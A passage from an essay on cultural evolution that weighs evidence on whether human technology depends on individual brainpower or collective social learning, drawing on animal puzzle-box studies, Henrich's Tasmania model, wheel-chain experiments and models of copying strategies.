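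The nine students did worse as the display time fell from 650 to 430 to 210 milliseconds. The shortest time is about as long as one eye movement takes, so nobody could scan the screen. Ayumu did equally well at all three display times and beat the students at the two shorter ones. His mother Ai, the best of the adult chimpanzees, did worse than the average student.

But the chimpanzees had worked with numerals on a touchscreen for years, and each had ten sessions of 50 trials, while each student had one session. When two people later practised the task, they matched Ayumu's accuracy. Some chimpanzees may still be faster than unpractised humans. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (2023), Ayumu and another chimpanzee, Cleo, responded to four numerals in about 0.7 seconds, while untrained adults took 1 to 1.5 seconds. Ai and a fourth chimpanzee were about as slow as the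 adults.

A chimpanzee can match a trained human at taking in a scene at a glance, which counts against the view that humans have the better brain in every respect. This does little to weaken Pinker's argument, which concerns reasoning about causes. The results also don't support the popular claim that chimpanzees have better memories than humans.

### Learning what nobody in the group could invent

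Two experiments published on the same day in March 2024 tested whether animals have cumulative culture in the strict sense, meaning that they can learn from others something they could not have worked out alone. The results challenged the assumption of many researchers that only humans can do this.

For *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Bridges, Royka and colleagues built a box with sugar water under a clear lid. A bee could turn the lid by pushing a red tab, but first she had to push aside a blue tab that blocked it, and she got no reward for that step. Three colonies had closed boxes in their flight arena for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and one for 24. No bee opened a box. The bees had a fair chance to work it out, since the average working life of a foraging bumblebee is around eight days.

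Even training a bee to do it was hard and took about two days. The bees would not touch the blue tab until the researchers put a temporary reward under it, and the researchers then had to withdraw the reward gradually so that the bees didn't give up. Each of 15 untrained bees then foraged alongside a trained one for 30 to 40 short sessions. Five of them learned to open the box, though they had never found a reward under the blue tab.

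How they learned is less clear. All five had watched a bee that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees paired with a demonstrator that made two separate pushes learned. If the technique made no difference, all five successes would still fall in the squeezing group about 8% of the time, so the pattern may be chance. But Bridges and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a bee following closely behind a squeezing bee ends up squeezing too, and reaches the sugar a moment later. She can then learn the route without imitating anything.

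van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, worked with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. Their box worked like a vending machine. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open against a spring, put the ball into a hole and let the drawer slide back, and peanuts came out. For three months the boxes stood in the enclosures with about 75 balls lying around each. The chimpanzees certainly wanted the peanuts, and each group once broke the lid off and helped itself. Nobody worked the drawer properly. The boxes stayed for another eight months, and the keepers never found a ball inside.

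The researchers then trained one female in each group, which took eight sessions of about 20 minutes, and let the others watch. Over the next two months 14 more chimpanzees learned the trick, each after seeing it work at least nine times. Using a statistical model of who had watched whom, the researchers estimated that a chimpanzee that had seen ten successes learned at least 5.6 times as fast as one that had seen none.

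This result bears on a long argument over whether ape traditions consist of "latent solutions", things any ape could discover for itself, as Claudio Tennie, a co-author of both studies by Reindl, and others think. On this view, seeing a companion at a termite mound may draw an ape's attention to the mound, but the ape still works out the technique alone. Supporters note that captive chimpanzees have cracked nuts without a demonstration. But some wild chimpanzees had nuts and stones available for over a year and never cracked one, though they may not have liked nuts. The Zambian chimpanzees clearly did like peanuts, and none succeeded in eleven months, so it is hard to argue that the solution was easy to find.

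It is still unclear whether the chimpanzees copied the actions they saw. Watching others may have taught them only that balls and drawers belong together, and van Leeuwen and colleagues leave this question to later experiments. The second phase also differed from the first in that the box hung at the mesh of the indoor quarters and an experimenter handed out the peanuts, which could have kept the animals more interested. The chimpanzees varied widely in how much they learned from watching. Rachel learned after seeing nine successes, while Renate saw 406 and never learned. Toddlers in the 2007 battery succeeded on 86% of the social learning trials after a demonstration, although those problems were much simpler.

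In both experiments, animals learned a skill that their group had failed to invent. But humans designed the boxes and taught the first solvers, and no bee or chimpanzee later improved on the solution. It is hard to see how improvements could build up in bumblebees, because colonies in temperate regions die out each year and the young queens that survive may have had little chance to learn from experienced foragers.

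The candidates for real accumulation come from other research. Both 2024 papers cite an experiment in which homing pigeons flew in pairs and experimenters kept replacing one bird with a newcomer. The routes became more efficient over successive pairs, though a single pigeon could in theory have found the same route. The primatologist Christophe Boesch has argued that nut-cracking, honey extraction and termite fishing in wild chimpanzees all look like techniques that grew by additions. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* takes the argument seriously but notes that this history is inferred, since nobody watched the additions happen. Victoria Horner, commenting on the puzzle-box study in Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, thought that cumulative culture must be extremely rare in other species but doubted that chimpanzees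 lack it completely.

### Cultures that stop and a culture that keeps going

If animals can accumulate a little culture, accumulation can't be what makes humans unique. Morgan and Feldman (2024) draw this conclusion in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* and propose a different dividing line, as *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) had begun to do. They compared human culture with animal culture and with two other ways parents influence their young without changing the DNA sequence. One is epigenetic inheritance, in which offspring receive chemical marks that affect how their genes work. The other is the effect of a parent's own condition or behaviour on its offspring. They argue that change can build up in all of these systems but eventually reaches a limit outside humans. Human culture is *open-ended*, meaning that the range of things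 people can do and pass on has no evident limit.

Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives Morgan's examples of cultural accumulation in animals. A young leafcutter ant queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start a new colony, and after millions of years of this the farmed fungus differs genetically from the wild kind. Humpback whale songs spread between groups and become more complex. But these changes have stayed within fungus farming and singing and have not led to new kinds of activity.

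Morgan suspects that the limit lies in how animals think about their actions. When he makes breakfast for his sons, he has to get out the pots, combine the ingredients in the right order, cook them until they thicken and serve them. Each of these is a goal in itself, with smaller steps inside it. People can go on nesting steps within steps almost indefinitely, and perhaps other animals can't. The 2024 box experiments fit this idea quite well. The bees struggled only because the first step brought no reward, and the chimpanzees had to fetch a ball that was useful only for something they would do later. In both experiments a demonstration got some animals across a gap of one or two steps, but neither tested gaps of ten or twenty.

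If Morgan is right, the ability that makes human culture special belongs to individual brains. This would support the brainpower account more than the title of his paper with Feldman suggests, because better copying alone would not have been enough. His idea is still a hypothesis, and the reasoning behind it is open to challenge, because other animals may share an ability with us but have much less of it. Small differences in copying accuracy matter a great deal for long recipes. A learner who gets each step right 90% of the time will reproduce a 20-step recipe without error about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is about 82%. Faithful copying could therefore explain much of the human lead even if it isn't unique to humans.

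A culture may also need more than capable brains to keep growing. *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (Winters and Charbonneau, 2026) simulates a society as two strings of ones and zeros, one for its techniques and knowledge and one for the problems it is trying to solve. The closer the match, the more resources the society gets. Longer strings can yield more resources but also take more to maintain. The society uses its resources to change both strings, partly at random and partly by keeping changes that improve the match. In most runs it exhausts its resources and growth stops. Growth continues only when the problems expand along with the techniques, with enough randomness to keep disrupting the match and enough selection to restore it. The model contains no individuals, so it can't show which mental abilities a society needs. But it suggests why a species might have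 all of them and still make much the same tools for a very long time.

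## Tasmania and the size of the group

A people can also end up with simpler tools than their ancestors had. The most disputed example is Tasmania, an island off south-eastern Australia. People walked there across a land bridge some 34,000 years ago. The rising sea covered the bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and as far as anyone knows the Tasmanians met no other people until European ships arrived. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) proposed that they lost part of their technology because there were too few of them to keep it going.

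### What disappeared from Tasmania

When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items. Men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, stones and throwing clubs. Aboriginal people on the mainland, 200 kilometres to the north, had nearly all the same tools and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets, ground-edge axes and fishing spears with several prongs. In winter, mainlanders in the south wore possum-skin cloaks, while Tasmanians slung a wallaby skin over their shoulders and rubbed grease or ochre on the rest of their bodies.

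The Tasmanians may never have had boomerangs or nets, so their short list of tools doesn't prove that they lost any. The direct evidence of loss comes from bone tools, which people in Tasmania were making at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers about 7,000 years old, and fifteen for every bone tool in layers about 4,000 years old. By about 3,500 years ago, bone tools had disappeared from the archaeological record.

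Fish bones, common at sites from 8,000 to 5,000 years ago, also disappear by about 3,800 years ago. European visitors described Tasmanians who were amazed at the ships' catches and disgusted at the thought of eating them. The archaeologist Everett Bassett suspects that the early fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich points out that seal bones continue after the fish bones stop, but adds that his argument doesn't depend on fishing. Tasmanian stone tools, meanwhile, became somewhat smaller and finer, so whatever happened did not affect every craft.

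### How a skill can fade among capable people

Henrich's model shows how a group could lose a useful skill even though everyone tries to learn from the best. In the model, N people practise a skill such as net-making, and every learner in the next generation copies the best net-maker. Most learners end up worse than the expert, but a few end up better through luck or a good idea. The most common result falls short of the expert's skill by α, and β measures how widely the results vary. Henrich assumed that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side.

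Learners have the advantage of a good example. The best of N people exceeds the average person by about β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Copying then costs them something. The most common loss is α, but the long upper tail makes the average loss a little smaller, α − βε, where ε is a constant of about 0.577. Subtracting the loss from the advantage gives the change in the group's average skill, z̄, from one generation to the next:

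Δz̄ = β ln N − (α − βε) = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Skill holds steady when this change is zero, which happens when ln N = α/β − ε, or

N = exp(α/β − ε)

where exp means that the number e, about 2.718, is raised to the power in brackets. A skill is hard to keep if copying usually costs a lot (a large α) and learners' results vary little (a small β). Henrich compares a simpler skill, for which α/β is 7, with a more complex one, for which it is 9.

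| | Simpler skill (α/β = 7) | Complex skill (α/β = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Learners needed to hold steady | about 620 | about 4,550 |
| Change per generation with 4,000 learners | +1.87β | −0.13β |
| Change per generation with 1,000 learners | +0.48β | −1.52β |

A population with 4,000 learners therefore keeps improving at the simpler skill and slowly loses the complex one. (Henrich writes that the complex skill still improves slightly at 4,000, but his formula gives a slight loss.) If the number falls to 1,000, the simpler skill still improves, while the complex one declines more than ten times as fast as before. This would explain how stone tools could get better in Tasmania while other crafts disappeared.

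The thresholds reflect how often a learner surpasses the expert, which is about once in 1,100 attempts for the simpler skill and about once in 8,100 for the complex one. In a large group, someone is likely to do this in most generations. In a small group, the best learner usually falls a little short, and the next generation starts from that lower level. A gifted person might reinvent a fine net, but the skill would then decline in the same way, perhaps before leaving any trace for archaeologists.

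N counts only the people who might learn the skill. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. He leaves out children, and also one sex because men and women did different work, which brings the number to about 1,000. Leaving out older people as well gives 800. Before the sea rose, N would also have included mainlanders in contact with the Tasmanians.

Nobody measured α and β for a Tasmanian craft, so the ratios of 7 and 9 are illustrations. The model also lets skill rise or fall indefinitely. In the tutorial *Model 9*, Mesoudi reproduces Henrich's result by simulation and suggests a more realistic version in which copying gets harder as the skill improves, so progress slows.

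### Islands, kayaks and laboratory groups

If the model is right, larger populations should have more elaborate technology. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested this in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010) by counting the kinds of tool that ten island societies used to get food from the sea. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Contact with other islands seemed to help too. Yap, which had a lot of contact, had 43 kinds of tool and fewer than 5,000 people, while the more isolated Manus had 28 kinds and 13,000 people. Ten societies is a small sample, though, and leaving out Hawaii lowers the correlation between the number of kinds and the logarithm of population from about 0.86 to 0.68.

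Other islanders lost things they clearly needed. In the early twentieth century the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers found that people in the Torres Islands, in northern Vanuatu, had only flimsy bamboo rafts that were useless for fishing, although their ancestors must have come in seaworthy canoes and the islands had suitable wood. People in the neighbouring Banks Islands had gone without canoes for a time and then gradually relearned to build them, though not as well as before.

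Boyd and colleagues described the best-documented case, the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, in their 2011 reply to Pinker. Explorers who wintered with this small, isolated group in the 1850s and 1860s found that it had no kayaks, bows and arrows, or fishing spears. The group couldn't hunt caribou and caught few of the Arctic char that filled the local streams. An epidemic in the 1820s had apparently killed the older people who knew how to make these things, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings. Around 1862 a party of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed the Polar Inuit how to make the missing tools, which they adopted at once.

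The Polar Inuit took up kayaks again so quickly that it is hard to argue they had stopped needing them. For some forty years, capable adults who knew that such boats existed had failed to rebuild them. But the group lost the skill suddenly, when the experts died, not through generations of slightly worse copying. The case is therefore stronger evidence that a small group can't easily recover lost know-how than it is for Henrich's formula of how groups lose it.

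Laboratory experiments can vary the size of a group while keeping everything else the same. In a computer game that Derex and colleagues ran in 2013, groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 players saw demonstrations of how to make a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net, which earned more than the arrowhead. The small groups were much more likely to lose the ability to make the net and fall back on the arrowhead. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe a 2014 experiment of their own in which people learned climbing knots or photo editing from either one or five members of the previous "generation" of participants. By the last generation, the worst performer with five teachers did better than the best performer with one. This experiment varied the number of teachers, not the size of the group, so it mainly shows the value of being well connected.

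An experiment with paper aeroplanes gave a different result. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Nicolas Fay and colleagues had 543 people build planes after seeing one, two or four planes from the previous generation, or practise alone. Among those who saw earlier planes, flight distances improved over the generations only when they saw a single plane, and people practising alone improved about as much. People who saw four planes had better examples to copy but seemed to have trouble picking out and remembering what made the best one fly far. A larger group helps only if learners can tell who is worth copying and can take in what they see.

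### Did the Tasmanians need what they gave up?

Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians were better off without the missing items. Ron Vanderwal argued that grease and ochre may protect skin from a cold, wet climate better than clothing does. Harry Allen argued that people who could hunt seals and fat seabirds had good reason to give up fish.

Henrich answers by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, which lies ten degrees further south than southern Tasmania and has similar vegetation and the same incessant cold wind. Like the Tasmanians, the Ona and Yahgan who lived there hunted seals and birds and gathered shellfish. But they had bows, nets, several kinds of barbed spear and sewn capes, and they ate a lot of fish. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. The Ona and Yahgan were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and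 picked up ideas from larger populations to the north.

The comparison shows that nets and warm clothes can be useful on a cold coast. It can't show that each tool was worth the effort in Tasmania, where the animals were different. Henrich objects that his opponents would have to explain why each item was missing from every part of the island for thousands of years. That would be hard if the Tasmanians had once had all these things, but for most of the items nobody knows whether they did.

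Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) challenge this account in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They say that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that they are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on something rough. The Tasmanians continued to make woven baskets, waterproof shelters, shell necklaces and bark canoes, all of which take more skill. They also passed on a large body of songs, dances and stories. According to the model, the hardest skills should disappear first, but in Tasmania an easy one did.

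Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that little depends on one example, and they leave Tasmania for a separate paper. They do suggest considering everything the bone tools were used for. If people used the points to sew winter clothing, they may also have lost tailoring, which is much harder than sharpening a bone. That is possible, but the evidence is indirect, such as wear on the tools. The two sides also disagree about the canoes, which Vaesen and colleagues call seaworthy and Henrich calls crude rafts that women sometimes had to pull along while swimming. Because the only certain loss is of a simple tool, Tasmania is weaker evidence for the model than its fame suggests.

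### Counting tools and counting people

Vaesen and colleagues also reviewed eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation of how elaborate a society's technology is. Only Kline and Boyd's study and a study of 45 small farming and herding societies found that size mattered. Of the other six, many of them about hunter-gatherers, four found that only environmental risk predicted toolkits. Researchers estimate this risk from measures of climate and food supply. The idea is that people put more work into making tools reliable where a failed hunt can mean starvation. A fifth study found that both risk and how often people moved camp made a difference.

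Even the two positive results may have another cause, which neither study controlled for. Larger societies have more specialists, such as carpenters and smiths, who get better because they practise one craft all year.

Henrich and colleagues reply that the negative studies measured the wrong population. The model's N is the number of people who learn from one another, and a census of one band is a poor measure of that. The North American data treat nine Shoshone groups as separate populations, although they intermarried, raided together and held yearly rituals. Several of the Californian groups traded so much that they shared a shell currency. The population figures are also doubtful. The source that most of these studies used matches an older, careful review for only one of 15 Californian groups. It lists 360 people for the North Foothills Yokuts, while the review lists 3,900. Three of the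 six negative studies also used the same or very similar data, so their results aren't independent.

These are good reasons to give the negative results less weight, but not to count them as support for the theory. If it is this hard to tell who learned from whom, a positive correlation with census size is also hard to interpret. To test the theory, researchers need to choose a measure of contact before they count the tools. Henrich and colleagues also say that climate and population can both matter, which is sensible, but it means that a link between risk and toolkits no longer counts against their theory.

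Newer tests use patents, which provide much more data. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite an analysis of United States records from 1880 to 1940, in which counties with more people produced more patents per person. The effect was stronger in counties with a greater variety of surnames, a rough measure of varied backgrounds. Another study found that patents per person doubled in the two decades after a railway reached a county. Inventive people may move to busy places, which would explain part of this pattern. The researchers tried to account for this by comparing people with the same surname in different counties and by using historical accidents, such as famines abroad, that sent immigrants to some counties and not others. This is better evidence than the toolkit studies offer, but it concerns a society with schools, patent offices and professional inventors.

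Too much contact can also make a group do worse, because if everyone copies the current best solution, nobody develops the alternatives. In experiments, groups divided into partly separate teams have sometimes done better than groups in which everyone could see everyone else's work.

### Whom people copy

In his formula, Henrich assumes that every learner can find and copy the most skilled person. Vaesen and colleagues find this unrealistic, because fieldwork in small societies suggests that children mostly learn from their parents. In their simulations, the link between population size and skill disappears if people learn only from their parents or copy whatever is most common.

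Henrich had already considered learners who copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise. This multiplies the whole right-hand side of his formula by p. Change becomes slower, but the population needed to hold a skill steady stays the same, provided that children who copy their parents do neither better nor worse on average. So the result fails only if nobody ever learns from anyone outside the family, which is rare. Aka foragers in central Africa say they learned most skills from a parent, but boys learn elephant hunting from great hunters. A study in Tonga found that women weavers learned from the most skilled, and that their results fitted the Gumbel curve.

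Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that a group would give up a tool just because its members became less skilled with it. If people with nets catch 90 fish a day instead of 100, they might practise more, trade for food or put up with the smaller catch. Henrich and colleagues answer that many tools stop working altogether rather than getting slightly worse. For example, a hunter who no longer knows how to make a bowstring has no usable bow.

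The philosopher Kim Sterelny raises a more basic doubt about the kind of learning in the model. In *Niche Construction, Cumulative Culture, and the Social Transmission of Expertise* (2023), he argues that nobody can learn tracking or stone-working by copying one expert's movements, because every trail and every stone is different. Novices combine what they see, what several people tell them and a great deal of practice. On this account, learners still need a community that gives them time, materials and advice, but their own judgement plays a larger part in keeping a skill alive than it does in the model.

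### Equal brains and unequal toolkits

Rhys Jones, the archaeologist who did much of the Tasmanian fieldwork, wrote of a "slow strangulation of the mind". Henrich rejects this, and nothing in the record supports it. The Tasmanians had the same kind of brain as the mainlanders, and genetic drift had hardly separated the two populations. The difference between their toolkits must come from something else, whether population size, the environment or chance differences in what each group invented. A people's tools are therefore a poor guide to their intelligence. The technology of the Polar Inuit, for example, changed within a few years after 1862, although their brains were the same as before.

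Henrich and Muthukrishna's experiments don't establish their stronger claim that the collective brain dominates any differences among individual brains. The participants were ordinary adults of similar ability, so the results can't show how much a very different brain would matter. The Tasmanian case has the same limitation.

Henrich's own formula gives individual ability a large role, because α and β depend on the learner as well as the skill. People who understand why a net holds will make fewer mistakes in copying it and have better ideas for improving it. If that understanding lowers α/β from 9 to 7, the number of learners needed to maintain the skill falls from about 4,550 to 620, which helps as much as a sevenfold increase in population. Learners with a ratio of 12 would need a group of more than 90,000. The variety of their attempts also matters, because a large group gains little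 from its size if everyone makes the same mistake. Many copies of one AI system could have the same problem.

On this reading, individual brainpower determines how many people are needed to maintain a given technology, and the size of the connected group determines whether there are enough. The cultural account explains why equally intelligent peoples can have very different technology, while the brainpower account can still explain why chimpanzees have never made nets, regardless of their numbers.

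## Was a good copier the main thing evolution had to find?

Chimpanzees may have no nets because they reason too poorly to invent one, or because they copy one another too poorly to build on a first attempt. If poor copying is the reason, the main thing evolution had to find was a good copier. The copying explanation only works if tools can improve even when the people making them don't fully understand them. In an experiment published in 2019, Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested whether this happens.

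### A wheel that got faster

Students in Lille tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as quickly as possible. The wheel had four spokes, and the weight on each spoke could sit in any of 12 positions, which gives 12⁴, or 20,736, possible wheels. A wheel is easier to set spinning when its weights are close to the axle, because this lowers its moment of inertia. It also starts faster when the weights are uneven and its centre of mass begins high up. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each had five tries, then passed the last two wheels and their speeds to the next student in the chain.

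The first students' final wheels took about 29 seconds to cover the metre, and the fifth students' took about 25. The chains had closed roughly 70% of the speed gap between the first students' wheels and the fastest possible wheel. After the five tries, each student also predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The first students got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got 4.5.

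In another 14 chains, the students also wrote a short theory for the next person. This didn't make the wheels faster, because few of the theories were much good. Of the 56 that students inherited, only six covered both factors and 18 covered neither. Students who read that the weights belonged near the axle mostly tried compact, balanced wheels, so they never saw how an uneven wheel performed. They understood the first factor better than students who had inherited no theory, but understood the second one worse.

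But the students had useful hunches about what to try and weren't copying blindly, since their uneven wheels tended to have the extra weight on the side where it helped. The experiment also didn't show that the task needed several generations, because nobody tested how well one student would do with 25 tries.

The test of understanding was a weak point. François Osiurak, a psychologist in Lyon, noticed that every question offered "no difference" as an answer, and that it was always wrong. Someone guessing evenly among the three answers would get 3.3 of the ten questions right, compared with 5 if that option were removed, and an unsure student might well choose "no difference". *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes how Osiurak's group rebuilt the wheel, wrote two tests of 24 questions without that answer, and added a control group that never worked with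 the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with speed.

In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran a third version of the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg and scored their written theories from 0 to 4. The theories improved by about 0.4 points a generation over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. Scores on the ten-pair test were not clearly related to theory quality or wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test measures how well people compare wheels, while the five tries had taught them to build wheels. But everyone after the first person in a chain had read a predecessor's theory, so some of the improvement may come from copying, which would mean that understanding accumulated across generations much as speed did.

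All three versions suggest that people can get close to the best wheel while only partly understanding why it works. The stronger claim, that their understanding doesn't improve as the wheel does, now looks doubtful.

### What Hadza bow makers know

A bow is much harder to design than a wheel with four weights, and the Hadza of northern Tanzania depend on theirs for most of their meat. Boys start making bows at about age three. According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), Jacob Harris and Brian Wood lived with Hadza hunters for several months. They asked 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, how small changes to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise of the shot.

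One question was about draw weight, the force it takes to pull the string back. A stronger pull stores more energy, so the arrow flies faster. Another was about brace height, the distance between the resting string and the inside of the bow. Raising it shortens the distance over which the string pushes the arrow, so the arrow leaves more slowly. Harris, Wood and Boyd compared the answers with engineering tests and found that the bow makers understood some of the trade-offs in their design but not others. Some of their choices seemed to follow custom. Older men knew no more than younger ones, and no small group of experts stood out.

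So a people can keep making an excellent bow without knowing why every part of it works. The interviews can't show how much the people who developed the design understood. Bow makers may also know more than they can put into words, just as most people can slice bread but would struggle to explain the mechanics of cutting. Harris doesn't think researchers have to choose between the two accounts, because makers in the study did seem to understand some parts of the technology.

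### The reasoning that copying needs

Osiurak and Reynaud (2020), in *The elephant in the room*, argue that even copying a tool takes a good deal of thought. It depends on what they call *technical reasoning*, the ability to work out what physical objects will do to one another and apply the lesson to new cases. Someone who has cut a tomato with a knife, for example, can see how a saw might cut a board. In their view, this ability lets people pick out the useful part of a demonstration, leave out the rest and think of an improvement. They conclude that technical reasoning makes the growth of technology possible and that learning from others speeds it up.

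Some of their evidence comes from patients with damage to the left side of the brain. Those who have trouble with familiar tools tend to have trouble with new ones too, which suggests that people don't use a hammer by recalling a stored list of movements. The damage often includes a small area of the left parietal lobe that is also active in healthy people, both when they think about using tools and when they watch somebody else use one. Osiurak and his colleagues also had chains of ten people build paper aeroplanes or wire towers. The learners' scores on a separate test of technical reasoning best predicted how well a chain did, whether its members could only watch or could also talk.

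Osiurak and Reynaud argue that reasoning can be useful without being right about everything. This is their reply to Boyd and colleagues' example of a young hunter who copies three features of his uncle's bow although only one matters. Six-month-old babies expect an object to stay up if it touches its support at all, and by nine months they also take into account how its weight is spread. The earlier belief is wrong, but babies can still use it to make predictions and then correct it. The students in Lille may have been in a similar position, since a theory that covers half the physics still rules out a lot of bad wheels.

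In *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, Derex (2022) distinguishes two kinds of progress. People can optimise a tool, bringing it closer to the best version of the same design, or they can add a new physical effect, which changes what the best version is. A chimpanzee can make a spear by biting a branch to a point, but biting crushes the fibres, which limits how sharp the spear can get no matter how careful the chimpanzee is. Cutting the point with a stone flake removes that limit, and hardening it in a fire removes the next one.

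Makers can improve a design with little insight. Over several centuries, the sound holes in violins and their ancestors changed from circles to f-shapes, which roughly doubled how efficiently the air inside produced sound. The rate of change is about what one would expect if makers copied instruments with small errors and the better-sounding ones survived, although deliberate tinkering may have helped.

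Adding a new effect is usually harder, because many effects are useless until somebody combines them with something else. Anyone can notice that a bent stick springs back, but it won't shoot anything without a string and an arrow. To invent the bow, someone had to imagine a use for the effect and keep working before there was any reward. Derex thinks this probably takes technical reasoning and the ability to pursue distant goals, as well as good social learning. He also thinks that adding new effects lets human culture keep improving, whereas optimising eventually runs out of improvements.

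This is a large concession from one of the designers of the wheel experiment. A species of excellent copiers could improve its tools and would sometimes discover new ones by accident, as when apes cracking nuts knock sharp flakes off a stone. But it would probably stop advancing long before it invented the bow. Understanding also matters when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that people who know why a technique works can adapt it when the usual materials run out, while those who know only the steps may be stuck.

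Osiurak and Reynaud's account still doesn't explain where technical reasoning came from, as the commentary *Where does the elephant come from?* (2020) points out. Copying may have helped produce it, if people with better tools had more to gain from reasoning about them.

### When copying pays

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed with a simple model that copying doesn't necessarily make a species prosper, even though it takes less effort than learning alone. Suppose the right technique is worth 10 units to whoever has it. Individual learners always find it but use up 4 units in doing so, which leaves them with 6. Copiers use up none and take over the technique of a random member of the previous generation. In each generation there is a 10% chance that the environment changes and makes everyone's old technique worthless.

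Let p be the share of copiers, u the chance of a change and q the average chance that a copier has the right technique. A copier succeeds if the environment has stayed the same and the person copied had the right technique. That person was either an individual learner or a copier who had succeeded, so

q = (1 − u)(1 − p + pq)

which gives

q = (1 − u)(1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − u))

With u = 0.1, the payoffs are as follows.

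| Share of copiers | Copier's average payoff | Individual learner's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 9.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 8.2 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| 83% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 95% | 3.1 | 6.0 | 3.2 |

The first copiers do very well because nearly everyone they might copy has checked the current environment. As copiers spread, they increasingly copy one another and pass on techniques that no longer work. Their share keeps growing as long as they do better than individual learners, until it reaches 83% and both types score 6, the same as everyone scored before anyone copied. The population is better off for a while, averaging 7.1 when half of its members copy, but copiers keep spreading past that point because they still do better than individual learners.

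The problem disappears if the same person can both copy and learn alone. In 2007 Magnus Enquist and colleagues described a "critical social learner", who copies first and learns alone only if the copied technique fails. In a population of such people, nine out of ten copy successfully and the tenth loses 4 finding the new technique. The average payoff is then 10 − 0.1 × 4 = 9.6, far above the 6 in Rogers' population. But people have to be able to tell when a technique has failed and find another one themselves. This is easy with a bow that won't shoot but very hard with cassava, because the harm may take years to appear.

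Rogers' model also leaves out techniques that nobody could find alone, because every individual learner in it finds the best technique in a single lifetime. The model is therefore weak evidence against the cultural account, which depends on such techniques.

### A tournament for copiers

In a computer tournament that Luke Rendell, Kevin Laland and colleagues reported in 2010, copying did much better than most theorists had expected. Each of the 104 entries was a strategy that determined when and how simulated individuals learned.

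Each of 100 individuals could learn any of 100 behaviours, a few with very high payoffs and most with low ones. The payoffs changed over time. In each round an individual could innovate, which taught it a new behaviour at random; observe, which showed it what another individual had just done and roughly what the payoff was; or perform a behaviour it already knew and receive the payoff. Individuals died at random, after 50 rounds on average, and those with higher payoffs were more likely to leave offspring that used the same strategy. A strategy's score was its final share of the population. After a series of pairwise contests, the best ten strategies all competed together.

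The winner was *discountmachine*, by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, two graduate students at Queen's University in Canada. It learned almost entirely by observing. Copying worked because individuals usually performed the best behaviour they knew, so observers were less likely to see bad ones. Suppose, for illustration, that payoffs follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so low values are common and high ones rare. Someone who has tried three behaviours and performs the best of them will earn 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.8, on average. An observer learns that behaviour in one round, while an innovator learns a random one worth 1 on average. If the person has tried ten behaviours, the one the observer learns is worth about 2.9 on average.

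The winner did more than copy, however. It gave old information less weight and estimated how fast the world was changing and whether another round of learning was likely to gain more than it gave up. Individuals earned no payoff in the rounds they spent learning, so when they learned mattered as well as whether they observed or innovated.

The rules also favoured copying in several ways. Innovation produced a behaviour at random, so intelligence gave an inventor no advantage. Observers could copy even the best behaviour in one round, and they also got an estimate of its value. Real learners may need years to acquire a skill and often can't see what it is worth. Copying errors sometimes gave an observer a behaviour that nobody had shown, so even a population of copiers would not run out of new ones. Because the list of 100 behaviours was fixed, nobody could improve one or combine two. The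 tournament shows why it helps to watch people who have already sorted good behaviours from bad, but it can't be used to compare copying with reasoning, because the rules gave no way to find a better behaviour by reasoning.

### How copying could get started

In the tournament, an individual that observed others learned nothing if nobody had performed a behaviour in the previous round. Human ancestors faced a less extreme version of this problem. An animal that copies accurately gains most when the animals around it know things it could not discover alone. But such knowledge builds up only after many animals have been copying accurately for a long time.

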